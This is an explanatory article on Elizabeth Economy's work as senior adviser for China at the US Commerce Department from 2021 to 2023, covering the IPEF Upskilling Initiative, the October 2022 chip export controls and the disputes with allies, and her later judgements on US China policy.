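# Elizabeth Economy as Senior Adviser for China at the US Commerce Department, 2021–2023

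## Economy's post at the Commerce Department and what is known of her work there

Elizabeth Economy is an American political scientist who studies China's politics and foreign policy. From 2021 to 2023 she was senior adviser for China to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Secretary of Commerce. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Economy has written and spoken about China for decades but has made only scattered remarks about her two years in the department, mostly in podcasts and interviews. They make fairly clear which parts of the job she was proud of, but it is much harder to tell which decisions she influenced.

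### Her career and the argument she brought to the job

Economy's first government job was at the Central Intelligence Agency, where in the summer of 1985 she became the analyst covering Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader. In an October 2023 interview for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, she recalled that nobody expected much of him then, and she used the story to warn against assuming that Xi Jinping's hold on China must last. She later earned a doctorate at the University of Michigan and directed Asia studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, for more than a decade. She moved to Hoover in 2020. Her earlier books are about China's environment, its search for natural resources and, in *The Third Revolution* (2018), Xi's accumulation of power.

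*The World According to China* came out in January 2022, when Economy was already in government. She argues that Xi wants to transform the international order, while other China specialists have debated whether Beijing wants to overturn it or only adjust it at the margins and make it safe for autocracies. She explained her view in December 2022 on the Democracy Paradox podcast, in *Elizabeth Economy in a Wide Ranging Conversation About China* (2022). She said Xi wants to take in all the territory he regards as Chinese, including Taiwan, a large part of the South China Sea and islands that Japan administers. He also wants China to dominate Asia, the United States to leave the region, and other governments and international bodies to accept Chinese norms such as state control of the internet. She thinks China exports parts of its political system rather than the whole, often through the Belt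 and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad. Her example was China helping Tanzania write internet laws.

In the book, Economy is less worried that Xi will succeed. She found no evidence that China had filled the gap left when the Trump administration pulled out of one international agreement after another, as many commentators had expected. China, she said, "wants the rights without the responsibilities". The party's methods also work less well on foreigners than on a population it can coerce. Beijing planned to have 1,000 Confucius Institutes, its centres for Chinese language and culture, by 2020, but ended up with about 540. She argued that the United States "cannot and should not attempt to match the BRI" (the Belt and Road) and should build on what it and its democratic allies already do well. Her descriptions of her work at Commerce closely match that advice,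 perhaps because she shaped the work, or perhaps because she described it in the terms of her new book.

### Trade promotion and export controls in one department

The Senate confirmed Raimondo, then governor of Rhode Island, by 84 votes to 15 on 2 March 2021. She took over a department with about 46,000 employees, as Skift (2021) reported, and an odd mix of bureaus that includes the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service. Two of the department's functions matter for China. It helps American companies sell abroad, partly through its Foreign Commercial Service, and it restricts some of their exports through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

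Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence, which permits a particular export to a particular customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, often even when the same goods could go to another buyer without one.

The department was active in both functions during Raimondo's first year, according to *Gina Raimondo*, a timeline by the Institute for China-America Studies. In April 2021 the department put seven Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation. In July it added 34 organisations, including 14 Chinese ones that it accused of enabling repression and surveillance in Xinjiang. In November it added eight Chinese technology organisations over quantum computing. Between the July and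 November listings, Raimondo said that the administration would continue to support American business ties with China. A listing also does not ban all sales. In August 2021 news broke that the department had licensed suppliers to sell certain car chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which was on the list, and some Republican lawmakers sharply criticised the decision.

In May 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken summed up the administration's China policy as investing at home, aligning with allies and competing with China. Raimondo thought something was missing, according to a Wire China article on how her department became central to that policy. *Raimondo Spells Out Biden's Strategy for Competing with China* (Ambrose, 2022) reports that in a speech at MIT that November, she described the aim as "as large a lead as possible" in three areas of technology, with room left for academic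 and economic relations.

An adviser to the Secretary works outside BIS and neither signs export control rules nor votes on additions to the Entity List. The bureau has its own head, an under secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms; Alan Estevez held that post when the October 2022 controls came out. The bureau's staff draft the rules and process licence applications, and a committee of officials from several departments votes on Entity List additions. An adviser can read drafts, brief the Secretary, argue in meetings and talk to companies, but her influence depends on how far the Secretary listens. Ted Dean, the Secretary's principal adviser on international affairs, also advised Raimondo on China policy, according to his university profile, the 21st Century China Center's *Ted Dean*.

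### When she started and when she left

Economy served from 2021 to 2023, according to her official biography, the Hoover Institution's *Elizabeth Economy*, but the exact months are unclear. The Wire China's *Elizabeth Economy on What the U.S. Should Want from China* (2025) describes a "two-year stint". She kept her fellowship at Hoover but was on leave from it throughout.

Her departure is easier to date than her start. In the October 2023 interview, the host, Peter Robinson, said that she had returned from Washington a week earlier and that Hamas had attacked Israel "last Saturday". The attack was on 7 October, so the interview took place in the following week, and Economy had returned around the start of the month. Her last working day at the department may have been somewhat earlier.

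Counting back two years from there puts her start in about autumn 2021. This is only an inference, and it conflicts with her remark in December 2022 that she had been sitting at the department "for two years right now". She was surely rounding up, since Donald Trump was still president two years before that.

No official notice of appointment that would settle the matter has surfaced. On 11 June 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) announced 19 new senior appointees, eleven of them in Raimondo's office, and Economy was not among them. She may have started later, or the department may never have announced her appointment, since a post like hers leaves few records. The government's directory of federal posts lists the Secretary's job, but not her chief of staff's, as requiring Senate confirmation (GPO, 2024), and a senior adviser also starts work without a public hearing.

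The gap affects which decisions can be connected with Economy. If she did start in the autumn, she arrived after the Entity List additions of April and July 2021 but before those of November.

### Enlisting American companies

Almost all the work Economy has described doing was on the promoting side of the department. She said in October 2023 that much of the department's strategy for the Indo-Pacific consisted of asking private companies to work with the government. The only project she has named as partly hers is a training programme under the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), the Biden administration's economic agreement with Asian and Pacific partners.

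President Biden launched IPEF in May 2022 with 13 other countries, not including China. It has four "pillars": trade, supply chains, clean energy and infrastructure, and a "fair economy", which covers matters such as corruption. Each country could choose which pillars to join. Economy said in December 2022 that Commerce led all of them except trade, but the department says that it leads the second and third and co-leads some provisions of the fourth. Another official, Sharon Yuan, represented Commerce in the talks. IPEF offered its members no tariff cuts, so the administration needed something else to show them, and Raimondo spoke of "tangible and concrete benefits" when she announced the training programme.

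Economy has said she worked on the IPEF Upskilling Initiative, which began on 8 September 2022 at a meeting of ministers in Los Angeles. By her account, the department hoped to sign up ten companies and got 14, and it asked each company to provide 500,000 training opportunities for women and girls in the poorer member countries.

U.S. Department of Commerce documents confirm the main numbers. The press release, *Commerce Department Launches the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF) Upskilling Initiative*, lists 14 companies, including Amazon, Apple, PayPal and Visa. According to the fact sheet, *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity Upskilling Initiative for Women and Girls*, each company pledged 500,000 or more opportunities by 2032. That is a total of at least seven million across eight countries: Brunei, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand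 and Vietnam.

Some of her other details are less exact. She said that IBM and Google were each promising a million. IBM did promise that, over five years, but Google's statement in the press release gives no figure, and Microsoft, which she did not mention, promised at least 1.8 million by 2025. She spoke of 14 technology companies, although the list includes two card networks and a consultancy, Edelman Global Advisory. Neither document mentions the original target of ten companies or Economy herself, so her own account is the only source for her part in the programme. *Remarks by Ambassador Katherine Tai at the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework* (Tai, 2022), the trade representative's page on the same event, reports that companies agreed to train 5,000 women, which may refer to a separate and much smaller pledge.

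The programme passed its target eight years ahead of schedule, according to the Asia Foundation (2024), the charity that helped to run it. The foundation dates the announcement to 7 June 2024, some months after Economy had left. By then the companies had delivered 10.9 million training opportunities and reached 5.2 million women and girls, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Raimondo Announces IPEF Upskilling Initiative Surpasses Commitment*.

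These numbers are large but hard to interpret. An "opportunity" can be an online course, and the department did not report how many people finished one or found work through it. Since the companies met a ten-year target in less than two years, either the target was low or they counted a good deal of training that they would have provided anyway. Economy partly conceded the second point when she said that many of the companies were already doing this sort of work in the region. In her view, the new part was bringing that work together in a branded partnership with the government. Comparing this branding with China's, she said that Japan invests more in Asia than China does, but few people notice because Japan has no branded program like the Belt and Road.

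That comparison explains why an adviser on China spent time on computer courses in Fiji. Economy mentioned the programme when her interviewer asked how the United States could use its own strengths instead of reacting to Beijing. Raimondo drew a more commercial link at an Atlantic Council event, where she cited IPEF as an example of an agreement that could help American companies interested in leaving China.

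Economy came away from the work with a high opinion of American business. Most of the big companies she dealt with, "two to one" by her account, were willing to do what the government asked, such as investing in Africa or training people in Asia. On export controls, she said, they asked only for clarity and consistency and promised to comply. She added that some people in the Biden administration had not expected this cooperation and "did not look at US business as patriotic actors", and she was pleased to have helped prove them wrong.

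She did not say who these people were, and nobody from the other side of the argument has answered her by name. Her evidence is also weaker than she made it sound. A large technology company's willingness to run a training programme, which costs it little and earns it goodwill with a dozen governments, is poor evidence of enthusiasm for export controls, which can shut it out of a market. A company that promises to obey the law once it is clear can also still lobby over what the law should be.

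### Warning companies about China

The other part of her outreach concerned what officials call de-risking, which means reducing dependence on China in sensitive goods and markets without ending trade with it. Economy described this work in late 2024 on *China Considered*, the Hoover Institution podcast she hosts, in a conversation with Melanie Hart, who had just left a similar post at the State Department. Economy said the Commerce Department had worked to educate American businesses about the dangers of relying too heavily on the Chinese market. She thought the effort had had "a pretty profound impact" and that many companies had learned from it.

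She said "we" throughout, so her own share of the work can't be separated from the department's. She mentioned no briefings, companies or figures. The department did issue warnings. In July 2021, probably before she arrived, it joined three other departments in a formal business advisory about the legal and data-privacy risks of operating in Hong Kong. It is harder to tell whether such warnings changed what companies did, because companies had their own reasons to worry, and executives could judge the risks from experience in China. By August 2023 Raimondo was passing on a complaint that China had become "uninvestable". She explained afterwards, in PBS's *U.S. Commerce Secretary discusses trip to China amid military and economic tensions*, that without some action from Beijing American businesses would "deem it as just too risky".

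### What she said in public while in office

Economy continued to give interviews while she was at the department, mostly about her book. NBR published *Elizabeth Economy on Her Book The World According to China* in February 2022. She also discussed the book with Bonnie Glaser in the German Marshall Fund's *China's Vision for the International System*, where the programme note includes the usual disclaimer that the views are her own. In December 2022, the host of *Democracy Paradox* also told listeners that her views were her own and not the official position of the department or the government.

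For most of that conversation she sounded like a scholar speaking for herself. She said that the United States should have joined the China-founded Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and that a Chinese attack on Taiwan was extremely likely once Xi believed it would succeed. Protests against China's strict Covid rules had just broken out, and she gently criticised colleagues, saying that some people in government, "including in our own", did not see why differences of opinion inside China mattered. Those who did, as she did, would be more inclined to keep talking to Beijing and to look for common ground on problems such as climate change.

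Economy stopped separating her views as a scholar from her role as an official when she discussed IPEF. She joked that the host was letting her "sell my current institution", and then spoke of what "we" had done. Her remarks on IPEF are therefore fair evidence of how the department wanted people to see the programme, despite her disclaimer. The interview offers no evidence on export controls because the subject never came up, even though the interview was published two months after the October 2022 controls.

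Two years later, when Hart said it was pleasant to no longer speak for a government, Economy replied that she was not sure she had ever "mastered the ability" to say only what the government told her to.

### Export rules and the August 2023 trip

No public document describes Economy's part in drafting an export control or any other rule. When Robinson raised the chip controls with her in October 2023, she discussed them as one piece of the administration's policy and mentioned no role of her own. She may have had one, since a Secretary would have good reason to ask a China adviser how Beijing would react to a new rule. But this is a guess from her job title, and it is equally plausible that the Secretary would ask this of an adviser who had no part in writing the controls.

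The same caution applies to the department's most visible diplomacy during Economy's time there, Raimondo's visit to Beijing and Shanghai from 27 to 30 August 2023. On 28 August Raimondo met China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, and they agreed to set up a working group on commercial issues, according to a readout in Air Freight News' *Secretary Raimondo meets with Minister of Commerce* (2023). The two governments also agreed to hold formal talks on export controls, though not on loosening them. McDonald (2023) reported from Beijing, in *Gina Raimondo's double message to China*, that Raimondo said the United States did not seek to decouple from China but that its answer on export controls was no.

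Economy was probably still in her post that week, since she returned to Hoover about a month later, and preparing such a visit is ordinary work for a China adviser. But no available source shows that she went on the trip. The official announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo to Travel to the People's Republic*, names no member of the delegation except Raimondo. When Robinson asked Economy in the October interview, six weeks after the visit, what she made of her time in Washington, she talked about the companies, and she did not mention the visit at any point in the interview.

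## The October 2022 chip export controls and the dispute over allies

Economy had been at the Commerce Department for about a year when BIS issued the October 2022 controls. Until then the bureau had mostly restricted particular Chinese buyers by putting them on the Entity List. The new rules restricted exports of whole classes of goods to all of China. The main rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), explained that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian industry to the armed forces, had made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons.

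The older approach had a poor record. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon chips to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university bought them through shell companies instead and kept building some of the world's leading supercomputers.

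### What the rules required

BIS phased in the controls over two weeks. The limits on chipmaking equipment took effect on 7 October, those on work by Americans on 12 October and the rest on 21 October.

The best-known part of the controls requires a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. Under the original rule, a chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips, excluding ordinary memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more in both directions combined, and also had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score was the number of operations the chip could do each second, in trillions (TOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that did 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scored 4,800.

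The controls included a data-transfer threshold because large AI models run on many chips at once, which constantly pass results to each other. According to CSIS, the White House wanted to restrict chips built for data centres but not the powerful chips in games consoles. BIS said it would review licence applications for anything above both thresholds with a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was close to a ban. It applied even to an American company running a data centre in China.

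Under the supercomputer rule, exporters need a licence for many chips and computers, including ones well below the thresholds, if they know the goods will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 6,400 square feet of floor space with racks of ordinary height.

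BIS restricted chipmaking equipment in two ways. It listed eleven kinds of machine, all of which deposit very thin layers of material on a chip, and required a licence to send them anywhere in China. It also required a licence for any item under US export rules, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would help make chips at a Chinese factory producing advanced ones. The limits depend on the type of chip:

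| Type of chip | What it does | A factory is covered if it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processing | Chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors |
| DRAM | Short-term memory | Chips of 18 nanometres or less |
| NAND | Long-term storage | Chips with 128 layers or more |

Exporters needed a licence to send chipmaking equipment, materials or software to a factory even if they did not know what it made. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese companies that were trying to build chipmaking machines. These limits affected factories that were already running. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel, according to CSIS. BIS said it would review licence applications case by case for factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies.

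The rules also restricted people. American citizens, residents and companies already needed a licence to help foreign weapons programmes, but generally only if they knew what their work was for. BIS now told them that they needed one to support advanced chip production in China even if they could not tell what the chips were for. This covered servicing machines that were themselves outside US export rules, so an American engineer now needed permission to maintain a Japanese machine at one of these factories.

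Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, admitted this had surprised many people. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of a think-tank event on 27 October, he said he was targeting people who made decisions or worked on the production lines and "was not trying to go after the billing clerk". When a reporter asked how many Americans had left their jobs or China because of the rule, he had no figure.

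Finally, BIS used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, needed a US licence if it reached the two thresholds, its maker used certain American software, technology or equipment, and the seller knew it was going to China. Every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, so in practice the rule covered all of them. Estevez said a Chinese company could no longer design such a chip, have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make it, and take it back to China. BIS applied a similar rule to supercomputers and a broader one to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

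### How Nvidia's A800 escaped the rule

The American company Nvidia's A100 was one of the main chips for AI work in 2022. Nvidia's data sheet gives its speed as 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 624 by 8 gives a score of 4,992. The score is the same at 16 bits, where the speed halves to 312 trillion. The data sheet also lists figures twice as high for a method that skips zeros, but BIS told exporters to ignore those. The A100 exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. It needed a licence because its score was 4 per cent over the threshold and its data transfer rate was exactly at the threshold.

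Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a substitute, the A800. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune cited a Chinese distributor's website, which gave the chip's data-transfer rate as 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had slowed the data transfer but not changed the processor, so the A800 still scored 4,992. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, and the A800 reached only the first. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to run faster, but an Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit.

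Nvidia had good reason to try, since it had expected $400 million of sales in China in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2023). It later sold a second chip there, the H800, that also stayed below the 600-gigabyte limit. This was legal and not very surprising. Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in December 2022 that policymakers should assume companies would look for workarounds, which she thought was not necessarily bad as long as Nvidia's sales did not come at the expense of national security.

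BIS released a revised rule on 17 October 2023. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials wrote that they had learned of chips outside the original limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The main change, explained in BIS's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), was that the data-transfer rate no longer counted. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800, so the A800 needed one too.

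Removing one threshold could have let buyers evade the controls in a new way, by linking together many smaller chips that each scored less than 4,800. BIS therefore added a test of "performance density", the score divided by the area of the chip. A data-centre chip with a score of only 1,600 now came under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more. For certain chips just below the new limits, sellers had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. BIS also required licences to sell controlled chips to any foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company.

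Economy had returned to the Hoover Institution about two weeks before the revision came out. BIS presumably drafted much of it while she was still at the department, but nothing on record connects her with the drafting.

### The case that officials made

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had announced the new aim in a speech on 16 September, three weeks before the October 2022 controls. He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

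The two aims lead to different rules. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead can raise its limits as technology improves, so its rival can keep buying older products. If it wants the largest possible lead, it leaves the limits where they are, and the products it allows to be sold fall further behind each year. At the CNAS event, an audience member asked Estevez whether the chip thresholds would rise over time. He called them a floor and said he expected "to be standing on that floor". He was less exact about Sullivan's aim, summing it up as "now just trying to keep ahead".

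Estevez said that the controls were purely about national security, which BIS did not balance against trade. He denied that the United States was trying to destroy China's economy or decouple from it. He argued that the rules covered only the best chips, which could go into radar, precision-guided weapons and systems for suppressing China's own population. Chinese factories could still make older chips for washing machines and car airbags.

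CSIS described the same rules much more harshly, as a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" aimed at large parts of China's technology industry. At the event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, suggested that the rules might damage China's economy more than its military. Estevez replied that national security would outweigh such concerns. Estevez's description is right about the range of products, since the thresholds spared most of the chips that China made or bought in 2022. But above those thresholds the rules applied to Chinese internet companies much as they did to army laboratories, and AI has many civilian uses, so CSIS was more accurate about who would be affected.

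Raimondo repeated Sullivan's phrase almost word for word in her speech at MIT on 30 November and said the United States was not seeking to decouple its economy from China's.

Sullivan, Estevez and Raimondo, not Economy, were the public voices of the policy. Estevez named several people working on the controls or the talks with allies, including Sullivan, Raimondo and Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who oversaw export licensing, but did not mention Economy. He also said that he did not coordinate with Marisa Lago, who ran the department's trade side, when he started work on a new control. Because Economy's known projects were mostly about promoting American business, this makes it a little less likely that she helped write the rules. The evidence is weak, though, because she advised Raimondo, not Lago, and Raimondo was closely involved.

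### "Coordinating, or informing"

The only comment on the controls attributed to Economy while she was in office is second-hand and concerns allies. In NBR's interview of 12 December 2022, *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*, Weinstein explained why South Korea worried her more than Japan or the Netherlands did. She said that Economy had "recently" described the problem by asking, "Is the U.S. coordinating, or informing its allies?" According to Weinstein, Economy also noted that countries like South Korea wished the controls had been more collaborative.

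Weinstein did not say where or when Economy made these remarks, and without a transcript their context is unknown. The question reads like a criticism of her own department. That reading would fit her book, which urges Washington to work through its allies, and her mild criticism of colleagues on a podcast the same month. But she may only have been reporting what allied governments were telling the department, which was part of a China adviser's job. Weinstein's second sentence suggests this, since it explicitly attributes the wish for more collaboration to South Korea. The sharper complaint, that Washington had just handed its allies a list of forbidden products, is Weinstein's own.

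The question was a good one, whoever's view it reflected. Estevez had said in October that the administration was talking to its allies and that "no one was surprised when we did this", which describes informing allies rather than consulting them. He also said the chip rules had caused little friction and that some governments liked the United States "to be the bad guy" because it gave them an excuse. Weinstein, and perhaps Economy, had heard a different account from the South Koreans.

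### Why Washington went first

When the administration announced the controls, it had been discussing chipmaking equipment with the Dutch and Japanese governments for a while. Asked why it had not waited for them, Estevez said that the rule was ready and that national security required it. He added that allies had told Washington to put its own "skin in the game", and he called the controls a "down payment" on a joint agreement. Weinstein suspected that politics had also affected the timing, with the midterm elections, a G20 summit and a meeting between Biden and Xi all due in November.

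Delay would also have given Chinese companies time to stock up. CSIS reported that they were already buying chipmaking equipment far faster than they needed it. In 2023, when companies complained that the rules had taken effect too quickly, BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

Acting alone seemed to carry little commercial risk at first because, as Estevez pointed out, only American companies made the eleven listed kinds of machine. He conceded that ASML of the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron of Japan could develop rival versions in time. But the rules also stopped American companies from supplying advanced Chinese factories with many other goods, some of which Chinese buyers could already get from Japanese or European competitors. A reporter at the event noted that Lam Research, an American equipment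 maker, was already warning of a large loss of sales in China. Estevez said equipment makers mainly wanted other countries to adopt the same limits.

Weinstein's main objection was that if Washington used the foreign direct product rule whenever it liked, allies would have less reason to cooperate later, because they could not be sure that cooperation would spare them. She accepted that acting alone was quicker and worked in the short run, but no ally wanted another country to govern its exports. South Korea had a further grievance, since the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's climate and energy law, had just excluded its carmakers from American subsidies for electric vehicles. Samsung and SK Hynix, its two big memory-chip makers, had factories in China and had received only one-year exemptions from the new controls.

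The department did respond to the Koreans. On 8 November, a month after the rules came out, BIS announced a working group with South Korea on export controls, according to *Dual-Use Export Controls to Be Focus of New U.S.-Korea Working Group*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm expected Washington to use the group to persuade Seoul to adopt similar controls, which may not have been the collaboration the Koreans had in mind.

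### What Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023

Estevez had been very confident of a deal with the Dutch and the Japanese, and in late January 2023 the two governments reached an understanding with Washington on chipmaking equipment. None of the three governments published the terms.

The Dutch trade minister announced new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March. They took effect on 1 September and required ASML to get a licence to export its more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. Japan announced on 31 March that it would control 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, etching and inspecting chips, and its rules took effect on 23 July. Few people doubted that China was the target, although both governments avoided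 naming it.

Chinese factories therefore had nine to eleven months after the American announcement to buy Japanese and Dutch machines that the new rules would later restrict. The allied controls were also narrower. Partly for legal reasons, neither government restricted what its own citizens could do at advanced Chinese factories, as the United States had. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, published in March 2025, argues that the international system for agreeing on export controls is too slow and inflexible for rules like the American ones, so the success of such rules depends on what allies can do outside that system.

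It is hard to say whether the "down payment" produced the agreement, because the talks were under way before October 2022 and the Dutch and Japanese might have agreed anyway. But they agreed less than four months after Washington acted, which suggests that going first had not badly damaged relations with them. Weinstein's warning had more support in October 2023, when BIS extended its controls to some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules had left out.

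By the end of that year, officials were making the critics' argument. Kendler (2023) told Congress that BIS sometimes had to act alone but that shared controls worked best. According to The Asia Business Daily's *US Secretary Raimondo*, Raimondo asked what good it did to cost American companies sales if China could get the technology from Germany, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. She wanted something like COCOM, the body through which Western countries jointly restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War.

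## Her judgements on the department's China policy since leaving

Alongside her Hoover fellowship, Economy has a post at WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that Blinken co-founded before he became Secretary of State. Since leaving the department, she has said in interviews and on her podcast that the chip controls have had mixed success and have pushed China to build its own chip industry faster.

### October 2023: good tools, no clear aim

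In the Hoover Institution interview of October 2023, Robinson asked her to grade the Trump and Biden administrations on China. She gave neither a grade, but credited Trump's officials with recognising the threat and said the Biden administration had not been clear enough about its overall objective. She said "managed competition" would probably not achieve what the United States wanted.

She rated the administration's actions more highly. She praised its spending on industry and research at home, its new limits on American investment in China and, above all, its repair of relations with allies. Dealing with China without allies "will get us nowhere", she said, citing technology controls as one example. She presented cooperation with allies as a strength of Biden's policy, although Washington had issued the October 2022 controls before Japan and the Netherlands agreed to theirs.

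Robinson also read her a charge by the historian Niall Ferguson, another Hoover fellow, that "the Biden administration aims to halt technological progress in China". She replied that the question was a little narrow, since the controls were only one part of the policy, but she did not answer the charge itself. Ferguson had a point, because seeking the largest possible lead means holding a rival back, but "halt" is too strong for rules that left China free to advance in batteries, cars and older chips.

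Ferguson had also compared cutting China off from advanced chips with cutting Japan off from oil in 1941, which he thought had driven Japan to gamble on a surprise attack. Economy answered that Xi had talked of taking Taiwan since he came to power, and that the issue was sovereignty rather than technology. This is a good answer about Xi's motives, but an embargo can still lead a country that already wants to attack to do so sooner.

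### "Mixed success"

She first assessed the controls themselves a year later, when Nyabiage and Lo interviewed her for the South China Morning Post in *How China and the US went from '90% cooperation to 90% competition'*. The paper's index to the series, SCMP's *Open Questions* (2024), dates the article to 30 September 2024. She said the controls targeted chips and equipment that Washington believed could have military uses. She did not think anyone had fully studied how well they worked, but her preliminary assessment, "based on what I've read", was that they were having "mixed success".

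That is cautious for someone who was in the department when it issued the rules. She may have been avoiding inside information, or there may have been little of it. Emily Kilcrease of the think tank CNAS told The Wire China (2024), shortly before the presidential election, that no dedicated office in the government was examining the strategy and its unintended consequences. In the same article, Economy said that the United States "has swung wide in its response" to China and should use the change of administration to find out which policies were working.

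She said more about the missing objective in a talk published on 26 November, PolicyEd's *Beyond Managed Competition* (2024). In her view, trying to out-compete China did not meet the full range of challenges it posed. Americans had to decide whether they still wanted to lead the world, and whether to de-risk from China or, as some members of Congress wanted, decouple from it. She also wanted a trade agenda and a bigger role for developing countries in matters such as AI governance. In a companion talk, PolicyEd's *Managed Competition & Competitive Coexistence* (2024), she warned against easing off just because Xi had suffered some setbacks. She mostly listed decisions for others to make, so her own objective is not much clearer.

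On 2 December 2024 she discussed the export controls on *China Considered*, her Hoover Institution podcast, with Jimmy Goodrich, a semiconductor specialist who advises the RAND Corporation. Goodrich thought it was too early to judge them, because the big package was only two years old and a new chip takes two or three years to design. He also said that China had stockpiled and smuggled chips and that enforcement had been weak. Economy then said that China was already committed to making its own chips, but that the controls had forced it "to move faster, to invest more".

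Goodrich agreed only in part. He said China had been investing in every restricted area before the controls. It had since invested more, and more widely, but he found it hard to say whether the controls or the general breakdown in relations had caused this. Economy did not press the point. She said she would never want people to think of export controls as "the one arrow in our quiver", and that funding the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act should also be essential.

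### The CHIPS and Science Act as the other half

Biden signed the act in August 2022, two months before the controls. Economy argues for it on the grounds that the United States depended too heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips and needed to make them as well as invent them. Goodrich told The Wire China that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 44 per cent in 1990 to around 12 per cent in 2020. In Goldman Sachs' *Elizabeth Economy on Competition with China* (March 2025), Economy called investment at home the most important element of American strategy over the previous four years. She counted the act as part of that, along with Biden's climate law and several agreements with allies.

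She told Nyabiage and Lo that the government was putting $39 billion into manufacturing and $13 billion into research and development, and that the act had attracted over $400 billion of private investment, a result she called "quite successful". The ratio of ten private dollars to each public one, which she repeated to Goodrich, is too high because it leaves out the act's 25 per cent tax credit for chip factories. Goodrich thought the credit was worth about twice as much as the grants, which would bring the public contribution to manufacturing to about $117 billion, more than a quarter of the private sum. Companies might also have built some of the factories without public money.

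Her statements about the research money seem to contradict each other. In their late-2024 conversation for the Hoover Institution, Melanie Hart said that Congress had given Commerce $52 billion. Economy corrected her, saying it was $39 billion "because the science part never got funded". But that autumn she had mentioned $13 billion for research.

She was probably thinking of a different part of the act. Congress appropriated the $39 billion and the $13 billion, which means it provided the money. It also authorised much larger budgets for the science agencies, but that money had to be voted in later budgets, and Congress then voted less. For the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, the act authorised about $15.6 billion for 2024, and Congress provided about $9.1 billion. The science budgets did fall far short of what the act authorised,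 but "never got funded" is an exaggeration, and Hart's figure was nearly right for the chip money.

### Her comments on Trump's policy, 2025–2026

Economy gave her fullest assessment of the controls in the Goldman Sachs interview. She said they were meant to prevent, "or at least delay", China's access to chips that power AI models and could undermine American security. That aim is broader than the military uses she had mentioned six months earlier, and closer to what the rules covered. In her view, China no longer had easy access to the best chips, but it had built up stockpiles and developed workarounds. She said Trump might relax some controls if he and Xi began negotiating a wider deal. She also warned that his freeze on National Science Foundation grants could weaken American innovation.

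By the summer Washington and Beijing were negotiating. At the Aspen Security Forum's panel *The China Challenge* (2025) on 16 July, Economy said that the administration had sent the head of BIS to trade talks in London, which suggested that export controls were up for negotiation. She said Biden officials had insisted that the controls were never negotiable because they concerned national security. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* supports her account of the past, arguing that governments used to adjust controls when a threat or a technology changed and did not use them as bargaining chips. The export control talks that Raimondo agreed to in Beijing in 2023 are also consistent with this account, since she refused to loosen any controls.

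Economy has also repeatedly pointed to China's persistence. She told Goldman Sachs that China had needed more than 30 years to become the leading maker of electric vehicles. Her 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *How China Wins the Future*, discusses the country's long-term plans for AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, according to *Beijing's Strategy to Seize the New Frontiers of Power*, a summary from the Mexican university UDLAP.

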